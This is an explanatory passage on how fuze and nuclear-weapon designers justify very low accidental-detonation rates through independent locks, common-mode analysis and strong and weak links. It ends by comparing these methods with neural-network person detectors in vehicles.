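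Supporting the one-in-a-million figure at 95% confidence through testing alone would require testing about 3 million fuzes. Designers instead combine safety features. For example, a shell's fuze may stay locked until the shock of firing releases one lock and the shell's spin releases another. If each lock fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. Engineers can test each lock thousands of times and explain why dropping a shell would not also make it spin.

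Fuze designers must also rule out any single failure that could arm the weapon before the sequence starts, and common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way. A fuze design report by NAWCWD, the US Navy's weapons development centre, has a section on each. The calculated rate is therefore believable only because the design analysis supports the multiplication.

The limits for nuclear weapons are stricter still. In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske issued criteria that limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and to one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Testing the first limit directly would take about 3 billion weapon lifetimes. Every organisation that designs, modifies or operates a nuclear weapon system for the Department of the Air Force must follow the department's *Safety Design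 Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020).

American weapon designers deal with common causes through "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link blocks the electrical energy needed for a detonation unless it receives a special signal. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. It fails early in a fire, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the heat destroys the strong link.

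Engineers can analyse how a lock or a link might fail from the physics of a few parts. They can't do the same for the millions of weights in a person detector, so they have no comparable basis for assigning the detector a failure probability far below what tests support. But a monitor that stops the vehicle when smoke or mud blocks the camera could serve as a weak link, as long as it acts before the same conditions disable the radar.
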